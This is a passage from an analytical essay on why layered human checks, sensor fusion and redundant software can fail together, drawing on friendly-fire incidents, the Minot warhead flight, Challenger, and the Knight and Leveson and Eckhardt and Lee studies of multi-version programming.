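The next check was visual identification. Each pilot flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which had fuel tanks on their sides, for Iraqi Hind helicopters carrying weapons. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman had not been able to identify the helicopters but did not say so, and the lead pilot went ahead. The wingman was also the squadron's commander, so his failure to object may have been more persuasive to the lead pilot. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter.

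The Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS, could also have stopped the pilots. He had the authority to halt an attack, and standing orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The pilots did not report to him, but he was listening, and he testified that he was working out a plan in case the Iraqis had set a trap. He did not intervene because he thought the pilots were still only identifying the helicopters and did not expect them to fire so soon.

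The investigation board did not mention the pilots' failure to report, partly because the officer already knew about the interception and the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. But a report would have required the pilots to pause and the officer to answer. Without one, the pilots could take his silence as permission, and he could assume from theirs that they had not yet decided. Officials told GAO that the orders were meant to slow such encounters down and that the helicopters had posed no threat that justified haste.

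In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes part of the disaster to the way responsibility was spread among the AWACS crew. Several people could have spoken up, but none clearly had the job of doing so. Snook also describes a slower process he calls practical drift, in which daily practice moves away from written procedure. Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work but assumes that the others are following theirs. On this view, several human checks can fail together even if nobody is lazy.

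The record supports this reading better than the claim that people simply shirked. There is no evidence that the AWACS crew consciously left the warning to someone else, and the missing flight times and separate radio frequencies would have confused even people who were trying hard. The lead pilot came closer to relying on a backup. He asked his wingman for a second opinion, and when the wingman didn't object, he became more confident than a single look justified.

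It is uncertain whether fewer checks would have saved the helicopters. Without AWACS support, the pilots might have looked more carefully, or they might have fired sooner. The check that failed had worked a week earlier, when the Airborne Command Element ordered other F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft, though they obeyed only after ignoring several calls. After the shootdown, commanders kept the layers of checking and improved the information that passed between them. Within 24 hours, they had put helicopter flight times on the daily order.

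### Six warheads to Louisiana

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared a B-52 to carry twelve cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and technicians should already have replaced their nuclear warheads with dummies. The missiles hung from two pylons, six on each, with one pylon for each wing. One group was ready, but the other still had its nuclear warheads because planners had substituted one pylon for another and the schedule in use at the storage area did not show the change.

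Several people then had a chance to notice the warheads. The crew in the storage bunker had begun to inspect the missiles when a transport crew arrived early and towed both pylons away without checking that the inspection was complete. The munitions control centre approved the move without verifying the pylon's status. The loading crew spent hours attaching the missiles to the bomber without discovering the warheads. The B-52 then stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, because nobody knew it was carrying any.

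The next morning, a member of the flight crew examined only the six missiles under one wing, which had dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve. The pilot made no final check. The bomber flew to Barksdale and stood there for nine hours before the unloading crew noticed something unusual about some of the missiles. By the time a supervisor confirmed that the warheads were real, they had been outside proper control for about 36 hours.

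At Minot, the bunker crew, the transport crew, the control centre, the loading crew, the officer who signed and the pilot each missed a chance to notice the live warheads. Their checks were not independent. If they had been, and each had missed a live warhead one time in ten, all six would have missed it one time in a million. But a wrong schedule gave several people the same false expectation, and each approval made the next check seem less necessary. Earlier flights of the same kind had carried only dummies, so nobody expected to find anything else.

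Shirking and the wrong schedule probably reinforced each other. A check of the missiles themselves was supposed to catch errors in the paperwork, but people who trusted the paperwork had little reason to look. Norman also describes a "dedicated worker problem", in which conscientious people bypass safety measures that keep them from finishing a job on time, for example by propping open a locked door. At Minot, an informal way of scheduling the work had replaced the official tracking system.

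The incident was a loss of control over nuclear weapons, although the warheads' own safety devices made a nuclear explosion very unlikely. It does not prove that six checks were worse than one, since a lone inspector with the same schedule might also have trusted it. A later check did end the incident, when a member of the unloading crew at Barksdale did not rely on the series of people who had already treated the missiles as harmless.

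### The second O-ring

People who overcompensate take on a more dangerous task, rather than putting less effort into the same one as shirkers do. As an example, in another passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan cites research that attributed an increase in child poisonings to safety caps on aspirin bottles, because parents no longer bothered to put the bottles away. But the economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 2002 that child-resistant packaging had reduced aspirin deaths among young children by about a third. If so, any carelessness cancelled only part of the benefit.

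Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The unusually cold morning had stiffened both rings.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned about the cold the night before, and the company's managers at first supported a postponement. According to Sagan, all four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. One of them later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right about the first ring, and the answer was that the second would seal. The managers treated the rings as independent and did not consider that the same cold would weaken both, which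 led them to accept a launch they might otherwise have refused.

The more familiar explanation, an underlying theme of the official Rogers Commission inquiry, is that production pressure led officials to stretch the rules to get a successful launch that month. Sagan objects that the officials knew about the effects of cold, discussed them that night and followed NASA's safety procedures. His objection does not rule out production pressure, because pressure can influence how people judge evidence even when they follow every procedure.

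The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a third explanation, the "normalization of deviance". Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to NASA. The night before the launch, the engineers did not have the kind of data that the organisation's rules demanded, so the managers voted to launch. Sagan argues that people with such serious worries kept to the rules instead of demanding a delay because the second ring reassured them.

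This reassurance looks less reasonable given NASA's own classification of the booster joint. Dulac and colleagues explain that the agency labelled a component Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the shuttle, and 1R if a redundant function might prevent that. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had changed the joint from 1R to 1 in December 1982, because pressure could bend the joint open and prevent the second ring from sealing. More than three years later, the people deciding on the launch were still treating the second ring as a backup.

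On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in another of the booster's joints failed to seal, and the second was damaged but held. The second ring may have prevented a disaster, but its success may also have made people trust it more.

Vaughan found that people had gradually become used to danger in the same way before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, and a few days after the accident the programme's manager said of a large piece of foam, "We were comfortable with it." The shuttle had no backup for the heat shield that the foam damaged. People can therefore become used to a danger without relying on a backup, which makes Vaughan's explanation the more general one. Sagan's fits the final conversation about *Challenger* better, because the second ring was an answer to the engineers' specific worry. The explanations are compatible,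 since managers who wanted to launch and had become used to damaged rings would have been especially ready to accept that answer.

This still does not establish that the second ring did net harm, which would require knowing whether NASA would have launched in such cold with only one ring and how many earlier flights the second had saved. Carroll (2004) also replied to Sagan, in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*. As Ghaffarzadegan summarises it, Carroll argued that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe, so managers should consider how people will operate a system as well as how engineers have designed it.

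### Testing Sagan's mechanisms by simulation

Engineers often use fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that would bring down a system. In his reply to Sagan, Yellman also argued that event-sequence analysis, which follows failures in order, is usually better for calculating related failures. Order matters for human checks. At Minot, each crew's actions depended on what it believed the previous crew had done.

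Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation that also follows a system through time. An earlier conference version of the paper sets out the equations. In the simulation, two facilities need ten fully effective guards between them but start with eight. Administrators see the shortfall after a delay and hire more guards until security seems adequate. With no other effects included, security rises to the desired level.

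The first test adds infiltration by terrorists, which Ghaffarzadegan treats as the common-mode failure in Sagan's argument. Managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and beyond that number infiltrators get in more easily. Security rises at first but falls before reaching the target. Administrators respond by hiring more guards, which makes the problem worse, until they reach the budget limit.

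The extra guards do net harm in this model, but the model assumes that danger rises very steeply with infiltration. Going from ten guards to twelve raises the expected number of infiltrators from 0.005 to 0.12, and in the equations that fraction of an infiltrator more than doubles the terrorists' strength. The facilities then need about 22 effective guards instead of ten or eleven. Under a milder assumption, infiltration might only have reduced the benefit of the extra guards.

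In the second test, guards put in less effort once there are more than ten of them. Each is 70% as effective in a force of twelve and 55% as effective in a force of 20 or more. Administrators eventually restore security by hiring, but they need about 17 guards to do the work of ten. Ghaffarzadegan concludes that shirking alone wastes money without making the system backfire, though it worsens the damage from infiltration because more guards are needed.

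That conclusion depends on continued hiring. Twelve guards at 70% do the work of only 8.4, which is less than ten guards did before they began to shirk. If the budget ran out at twelve, shirking alone would have done net harm. The simulation avoids this outcome because its administrators can afford to hire more guards.

Under overcompensation, administrators open more risky facilities when security seems good and use them less when it seems poor. This alone does not make the system backfire, and it softens the effect of infiltration over the first four years. But the growing number of facilities uses up any margin of safety. In longer runs with infiltration, security eventually collapses regardless of the terrorists' initial strength, which affects only how long that takes.

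Ghaffarzadegan counts two hypotheses as supported, infiltration and shirking. He had no measurements of real guard forces, so his simulation shows what follows from Sagan's mechanisms under particular assumptions, not how strong they are in practice. Its most useful result is that infiltration became much less of a problem when administrators expanded their capacity to supervise guards along with the force. They could then add guards without losing control of them.

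## Combining sensors to identify targets

Air defence now depends on computers that perform sensor fusion, which means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. The combined estimate is usually better than any single sensor's. But fusion also adds steps at which the computer can attach accurate data to the wrong aircraft or count the same evidence twice. When it counts evidence twice, it treats one source as several, as the airmen at Minot did when they trusted one wrong schedule.

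### From a radar echo to a symbol on a screen

Suppose two warships are watching the same airspace. Each ship's radar sends out pulses and registers any echo that exceeds the background by a set threshold. A lower threshold picks up aircraft with fainter echoes, but also more birds, waves and electrical noise.

The computer then joins reports that seem to come from the same object into a track, a numbered running record of the object's position and movement. It predicts where each tracked object should be and adds a new report to the track if the report is close enough to the prediction, given the sensors' usual errors. If each radar has a standard error (a typical position error) of 100 metres, two independent reports of one aircraft will typically differ by about 141 metres. Reports 250 metres apart may well describe one aircraft, while reports a kilometre apart probably describe two. But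 if a faulty alignment shifts all of one ship's reports by a kilometre, a single aircraft can appear as two tracks. The computer can also merge two aircraft that fly close together into one track.

Once it has matched the reports, the computer combines them and gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. If *A* and *B* are the variances of two independent estimates (the squares of their standard errors), the best combined estimate has a variance *C*, where

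1/*C* = 1/*A* + 1/*B*.

For two radars with standard errors of 100 metres, the combined standard error is 71 metres.

The computer and crew then classify the object using speed, altitude, flight plans, radio emissions and IFF replies. A coded IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the aircraft's transmitter or the ship's receiver may be faulty. Finally, the screen displays a symbol and a track number. Operators refer to the aircraft by that number, often without seeing which sensors supplied the identification or how reliable they were.

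Combining sensors helps most when they have different strengths. Suppose a radar measures an aircraft's distance to within 50 metres but its direction only to within half a degree, which is 436 metres sideways at a range of 50 kilometres. An infrared camera can't measure distance well, but it may measure direction ten times more precisely. Together they locate the aircraft to within about 50 metres in distance and 44 metres sideways, about a tenth of the area given by the radar alone. A second sensor can also keep tracking an aircraft that the first has lost behind a hill or in cloud.

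### When one piece of evidence counts twice

Suppose the odds that an approaching aircraft is hostile are 1 to 100. A sensor then produces a report that is ten times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, which makes them 1 to 10. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by ten again and makes them even. But if the second report only repeats the first, it contains no new evidence, and the odds should stay at 1 to 10.

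| Reports of "hostile" | Chance that the aircraft is hostile, if the reports are independent | Chance, if they all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

A computer that treats three copies of one report as independent therefore calculates a 91% chance that an aircraft is hostile, when the correct figure is 9%. Few officers would fire at 9%, but many might at 91%. Double counting can do net harm even if every sensor performs as designed. It can also let a real missile through if the computer counts copies of a "friendly" report as independent.

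Networks can easily duplicate sensor data. A ship may send its track of a target to an aircraft, which combines it with its own data and broadcasts the result. If the ship then combines the broadcast with its original track, it counts its own measurements twice. Each further exchange can raise the calculated confidence without any new measurement.

Shared errors also limit how much combining sensors improves a position estimate. If two estimates each have variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging halves the variance. When the correlation is 0.9, averaging cuts the variance by only 5%, so a standard error of 100 metres falls to 97 metres instead of 71. Adding more such sensors hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.9σ².

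A mistake about the correlation matters even though the average is still slightly more accurate than either estimate, because the computer also uses the calculated error to decide which reports belong to a track. Suppose, for simplicity, that each new position is exact and that the computer rejects any position more than three standard errors from its estimate. With one radar and the right standard error, it wrongly rejects about 0.3% of positions. After averaging, it sets the limit at three times 71 metres although the real standard error is 97, so the extra sensor raises wrong rejections to about 3%. The aircraft may then lose its track and reappear under a new number, perhaps without its identification.

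### A cautious way to combine estimates

In 1997 the engineers Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published *covariance intersection*, a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are correlated. In its simplest form, the combined variance *C* is given by

1/*C* = ω/*A* + (1 − ω)/*B*,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The usual formula gives each estimate its full weight. Here the weights add up to one, so a repeated estimate cannot make the result look more certain. The method never understates the error, whatever the correlation, as long as neither original estimate understated its own.

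Covariance intersection is safer than the usual formula but less precise. For two radars with standard errors of 100 metres, it gives an error of 100 metres, whatever the value of ω. If the radars' errors are independent, the usual formula would correctly give 71 metres. The loss of precision is smaller when the sensors have different strengths. With the radar and camera described above, and ω set to one half, the errors are about 71 metres in distance and 62 metres sideways. The area of uncertainty is twice as large as with the usual formula, but a fifth of the area from the radar alone.

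The same principle, applied to identification, counts each of the two "hostile" reports at half strength. Together they multiply the odds by √10 × √10, or ten, which is correct if one report is a copy of the other. If the reports are independent, the odds should be even, but the cautious rule leaves them at 1 to 10. The rule reduces wrongful actions but increases the risk of failing to act when action is warranted.

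Networks can partly avoid this drawback by recording where each piece of evidence came from and removing anything already counted. Link 16, the main tactical data link of American and allied forces, uses a simpler rule, under which normally only the unit with the best data on a track reports it to the others. These methods protect against counting evidence twice, but they don't help if someone reads accurate data for the wrong aircraft.

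### The track number that changed aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. The *Vincennes* had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles, but its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

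The frigate USS *Sides* was also tracking the airliner. The *Vincennes* had given it track number 4474, and the *Sides* had given it 4131. As the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains, the Aegis computer correctly matched the two tracks and kept the number 4131. It then reassigned 4474 to an American Navy jet elsewhere.

Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* asked for an update on track 4474. His crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The airliner was climbing and approaching at about 360 knots. Rogers therefore heard that a suspected fighter, which was ignoring his radio warnings, was diving. According to a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute, he had already delayed his decision, and he authorised the missiles when the airliner was 11 miles away.

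Redundancy caused the confusion over the number. If the *Vincennes* had been tracking alone, there would have been no second number to match, and a question about 4474 would have produced data on the airliner. The failure came in the display and in conversation, where people kept using an old label. The two radars agreed on the aircraft's movements, and the computer had combined their tracks correctly. A rule against reusing track numbers so quickly would have removed this danger while keeping the second radar.

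But the crew already believed the aircraft was an F-14 before Rogers asked for the update, so redundancy did not cause that belief, which might have led him to fire anyway. Officials in 1988 emphasised the crew's state of mind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers and his crew had been under severe stress. The Pentagon also faulted an officer for passing information to Rogers without checking it properly. Crowe's endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) refers to several contributing factors. Crowe also said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack. This makes it more plausible that accurate altitude and speed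 data could have changed his decision, but nobody can be sure.

The *Sides* could also have prevented the shootdown. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and had none of the radar emissions of an F-14, and concluded that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. Unlike a shirking guard, Carlson had not reduced his own effort. His silence reduced the benefit of having a second ship, but it did not make the shootdown more likely than it would have been without the *Sides*.

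### Did Patriot radars create false missiles?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, it hit a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

The American investigation found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that its crew had fired in self-defence. It also concluded that the aircraft's IFF had probably not been working. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises a separate Royal Air Force inquiry, which questioned the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider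 picture of the airspace. Iraq was not thought to pose an anti-radiation missile threat there, so a short delay could have given the crew time to classify the aircraft correctly or compare its track with other sources.

On this account, the battery had too little redundancy. Its backup, IFF, failed, and a second source of information might have saved the Tornado. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot's wartime performance. It criticised IFF and the links that should have let different air defence systems compare their tracks.

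In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how additional radars could have caused trouble. He suggested that two similar Patriot radars in the same operating mode may have tracked one aircraft. A pulse from the second radar would bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly after the echo of the first radar's own pulse. Radars calculate distance from the time an echo takes to return, so the late pulse would look like a more distant object in the same direction. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would add 15 kilometres to the distance.

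The false object would also appear higher up, since the radar was pointed upwards at the aircraft. Postol calculated that, at certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the object's apparent altitude, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. A crew could then mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile attack because two radars were tracking it.

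Postol worked from estimated battery positions, and his title calls the explanation a guess. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crews in the F/A-18 case believed they were facing a ballistic missile, while the battery that shot down the Tornado mistook the real aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, not a distant ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, also describes interference between nearby Patriot radars as the likely source of the false track in his book *Army of None* (2018). It remains uncertain whether the interference followed Postol's mechanism and how much it contributed to the decision to fire.

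If Postol is right, the overlap between radars helped create the false missile, which a radar on its own would not have produced. Whether the overlap did net harm also depends on how many real missiles a battery would have missed without it. His mechanism requires the radars to be in the same mode, so running neighbouring radars in different modes might remove the false tracks and keep the coverage.

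### Three ways to recognise a friend

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser had three electronic aids for recognising friendly fighters. Its IFF system queried them directly. The fighters also broadcast their positions and identities over Link 16. A third system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), pooled radar measurements from ships and aircraft so they could all follow the same tracks.

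All three had known faults when the ship deployed, according to Shukla. In the week before the shootdown, watch officers logged an average of eleven IFF faults a day, when there should have been none. The IFF system failed and had to restart five more times in the last five hours. Nobody reported this to the strike group, whose standing orders called for fully working IFF on every ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Navy investigators who found that IFF information was sometimes out of date, missing from the screens or not matched to CEC tracks. Link 16 also went down for about three hours that evening.

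The ship's other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The airborne warning aircraft overhead had radar problems, and the *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a shift change then brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault. Crew members thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and two returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown". Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, according to Air Force Times.

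At about 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, the *Gettysburg* fired at the leading jet, which the ship's crew had misidentified as a cruise missile. The jet had descended to 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier for landing. Its two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. About 40 seconds later, the ship fired at the second jet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

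An example with invented figures shows why it mattered that the watch team did not know about the faults. Suppose an approaching track is a hundred times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile, and each identification system fails to recognise a friendly jet one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three systems miss the same jet only one time in a thousand, and the odds are ten to one that an unrecognised track is a missile. But if a shared fault blocks all three systems one time in 20, the odds are still about five to one that the track is a friendly jet. The officers at SAC in 1961 had faced a similar problem when all their lines went dead.

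There is some evidence of a shared fault on the *Gettysburg*. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that the central program that combined the ship's information could delay three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 identities and reports from operators who recognised aircraft by their radar emissions. One operator had identified the jet from its emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. Like the relay station in Colorado, the program would have been a single point of failure for three apparently separate sources.

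Eyer also writes that an operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar picked up the jet again, the crew labelled it a missile. The Aegis system is supposed to block a shot at any aircraft that gives a friendly reply, but this safeguard depended on the same faulty IFF. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its investigation, so his details are less certain than the official findings. Some of his account fits what Navy officers later told reporters. TWZ reports that the IFF software problem affected many ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

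Eyer is less convincing when he argues that a working CEC would have eliminated the risk of friendly fire, because the crew had other evidence and did not use it. By his own account, at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly. After the first shot, Air Force Times reports, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Under the strike group's system of "command by negation", subordinates could act unless a superior stopped them, so silence allowed an attack to continue, much as it had over Iraq in 1994.

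Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises poor cohesion and a lack of joint training. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

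The three identification systems contributed to this accident mostly by failing to prevent it. No extra sensor is known to have indicated a missile that did not exist, as one may have done in 2003. Redundancy could have contributed more directly if the crew treated the lack of a friendly identification as stronger evidence of a threat because several systems should have supplied one. A crew that knew its IFF was broken might have called the carrier before firing. The investigation's reference to a false belief supports this explanation, but the public evidence does not show how much weight the captain, who had spent hours under real attack, gave to the missing identification.

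Investigators have established much less about the American fighters lost to friendly fire in 2026. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributes the loss of three F-15Es on 2 March to Kuwaiti air defences but gives no cause. Later reports, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggest that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired at all three. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary official finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Neither finding explains how the attackers identified their targets, so these losses are not yet evidence about sensor fusion.

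### When a fusion network loses a sensor

The *Gettysburg* case also raises the general question of what a fusion system should do when one of its sensors deteriorates. Suppose a computer averages two independent position estimates, each with a standard error of 100 metres. If one sensor's error grows to 500 metres and the computer keeps the same weights, the average has a standard error of about 255 metres, compared with 100 metres for the healthy sensor alone. With equal weights, the average is worse than the first sensor alone once the second sensor's error is more than √3, or about 1.7, times that of the first.

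Many newer systems use neural networks that learn from examples how to combine sensors. Redundant data can make the learned weights more sensitive to sensor errors. If two sensors always give the same reading during training, a network can fit the training data exactly by adding half of each reading, or by taking three times the first and subtracting twice the second. If the first sensor is later wrong by one unit, the result is off by half a unit under the first rule and by three units under the second.

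In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019), Taewan Kim and Joydeep Ghosh showed that even a simple linear fusion model is not guaranteed to withstand noise in one source. They then trained a network to locate objects from camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and degraded one source at a time during training. The network became more robust to a single noisy source and kept its performance on clean data.

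A sensor can also fail completely. Chongjian Ge and colleagues designed a driving network called MetaBEV (2023) to cope with missing cameras or lidar. Without lidar data, MetaBEV scored 35.5 percentage points higher on a standard detection measure than an established fusion network, which had not learned to work well with the camera alone. In a 2024 benchmark called MultiCorrupt, Till Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five camera-and-lidar networks under ten kinds of degradation. How well each network held up depended on the type of degradation and on how the network combined its sensors, so a network that does well in fog may do poorly when its sensors are out of sync.

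Adding a source of data can reduce accuracy even when nothing is broken. In *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020), Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli trained networks to recognise human activities in video clips. Adding sound to the images lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.4%. The network began to overfit one source, memorising its training examples, while it was still learning useful patterns from the other. Wang and colleagues reversed the drop by adjusting how much each source contributed to training.

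These experiments used road scenes and video clips, so their figures do not predict how often a military network would misidentify an aircraft. But engineers can test weapon systems the same way, by degrading each sensor in turn and comparing the fused result with that of the best remaining sensor alone. Comparing it only with the fully working system would show how much performance had fallen, but not whether the crew would be safer with the damaged sensor switched off.

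## Autonomous agents as backups for one another

Autonomous agents can back one another up in at least three ways. Several programs can vote on a single decision, such as whether a radar track is a missile, or agents can check each other's work. A commander can also send more drones than a mission needs, so that the rest can finish it if some crash or the enemy shoots them down. Voting works badly when the programs make the same mistake, as does checking when each agent leaves a problem to the others. A swarm may cope well with losing drones but badly when faulty ones stay in it and only partly work.

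The evidence comes from experiments with programs written by students, language models and laboratory robots. None involved a fielded weapon, although the oldest used a simplified anti-missile system.

Downer describes how a backup failed on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup, running the same software on the same data, shut down for the same reason within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up. Since the 1970s, some engineers have tried to avoid this problem with N-version programming. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the versions then vote, as von Neumann's three machines did.

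### Twenty-seven programs for one interceptor

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted.

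They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

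Some pairs were much worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them, so as a backup it would have prevented none of those failures. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably not have shared a single failure.

The students misunderstood the same things without copying from one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected.

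Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misrepresenting it. The programmers were students, an obvious ground for objection, but the most experienced of them, who had worked on real-time systems at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several mistakes that appeared in other programs. A limitation that matters more for weapons is that Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of those outputs was the launch decision. Their figures therefore do not show how often two programs would have launched an interceptor by mistake.

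The experiment found a benefit from N-version programming, although it is sometimes cited as proof that the method does not work. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that Knight and Leveson also examined every possible group of three programs. With majority voting, these groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, and the gain would have been larger if the programs had failed independently. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a designer who already had one of the best versions could have made the system worse by adding two others and using majority voting.

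Designers also have to decide what happens when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red, and an Airbus flap control that disconnects itself so the crew can land by other means. A missile battery has no equally safe response. If it holds fire, it avoids a wrongful attack but may let a real missile through.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

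A year before the experiment was published in full, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained mathematically why separately written programs would fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. For example, two teams' programs may both handle a single aircraft in clear weather but struggle with two aircraft that cross in a storm.

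Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(x)². But a designer wants to know the chance for an input that has yet to arrive, which is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

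Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and a program fails on each with probability 0.001, while the other 10% are hard and it fails on each with probability 0.1. One program then fails on 1.09% of inputs. Two such programs both fail on 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.1%, of inputs. That is 8.4 times the rate expected if their failures were independent (about 0.012%), but still about one eleventh of the rate for one program alone. Nearly all of the shared failures come from the hard inputs. Once one program has failed, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 1.09% to about 9%.

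In the beta-factor model, joint failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire or a bad circuit card. Here, programs can fail together even when they and their teams have only the task in common.

In more reliable systems, failure rates can differ greatly from what independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants a majority vote to fail on less than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model the designer needs 17.

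Voting does more harm than good when failures come mainly from inputs that cause more than half of the programs to fail, because the majority is then usually wrong. The table compares the example above with one in which 1% of inputs cause 60% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures.

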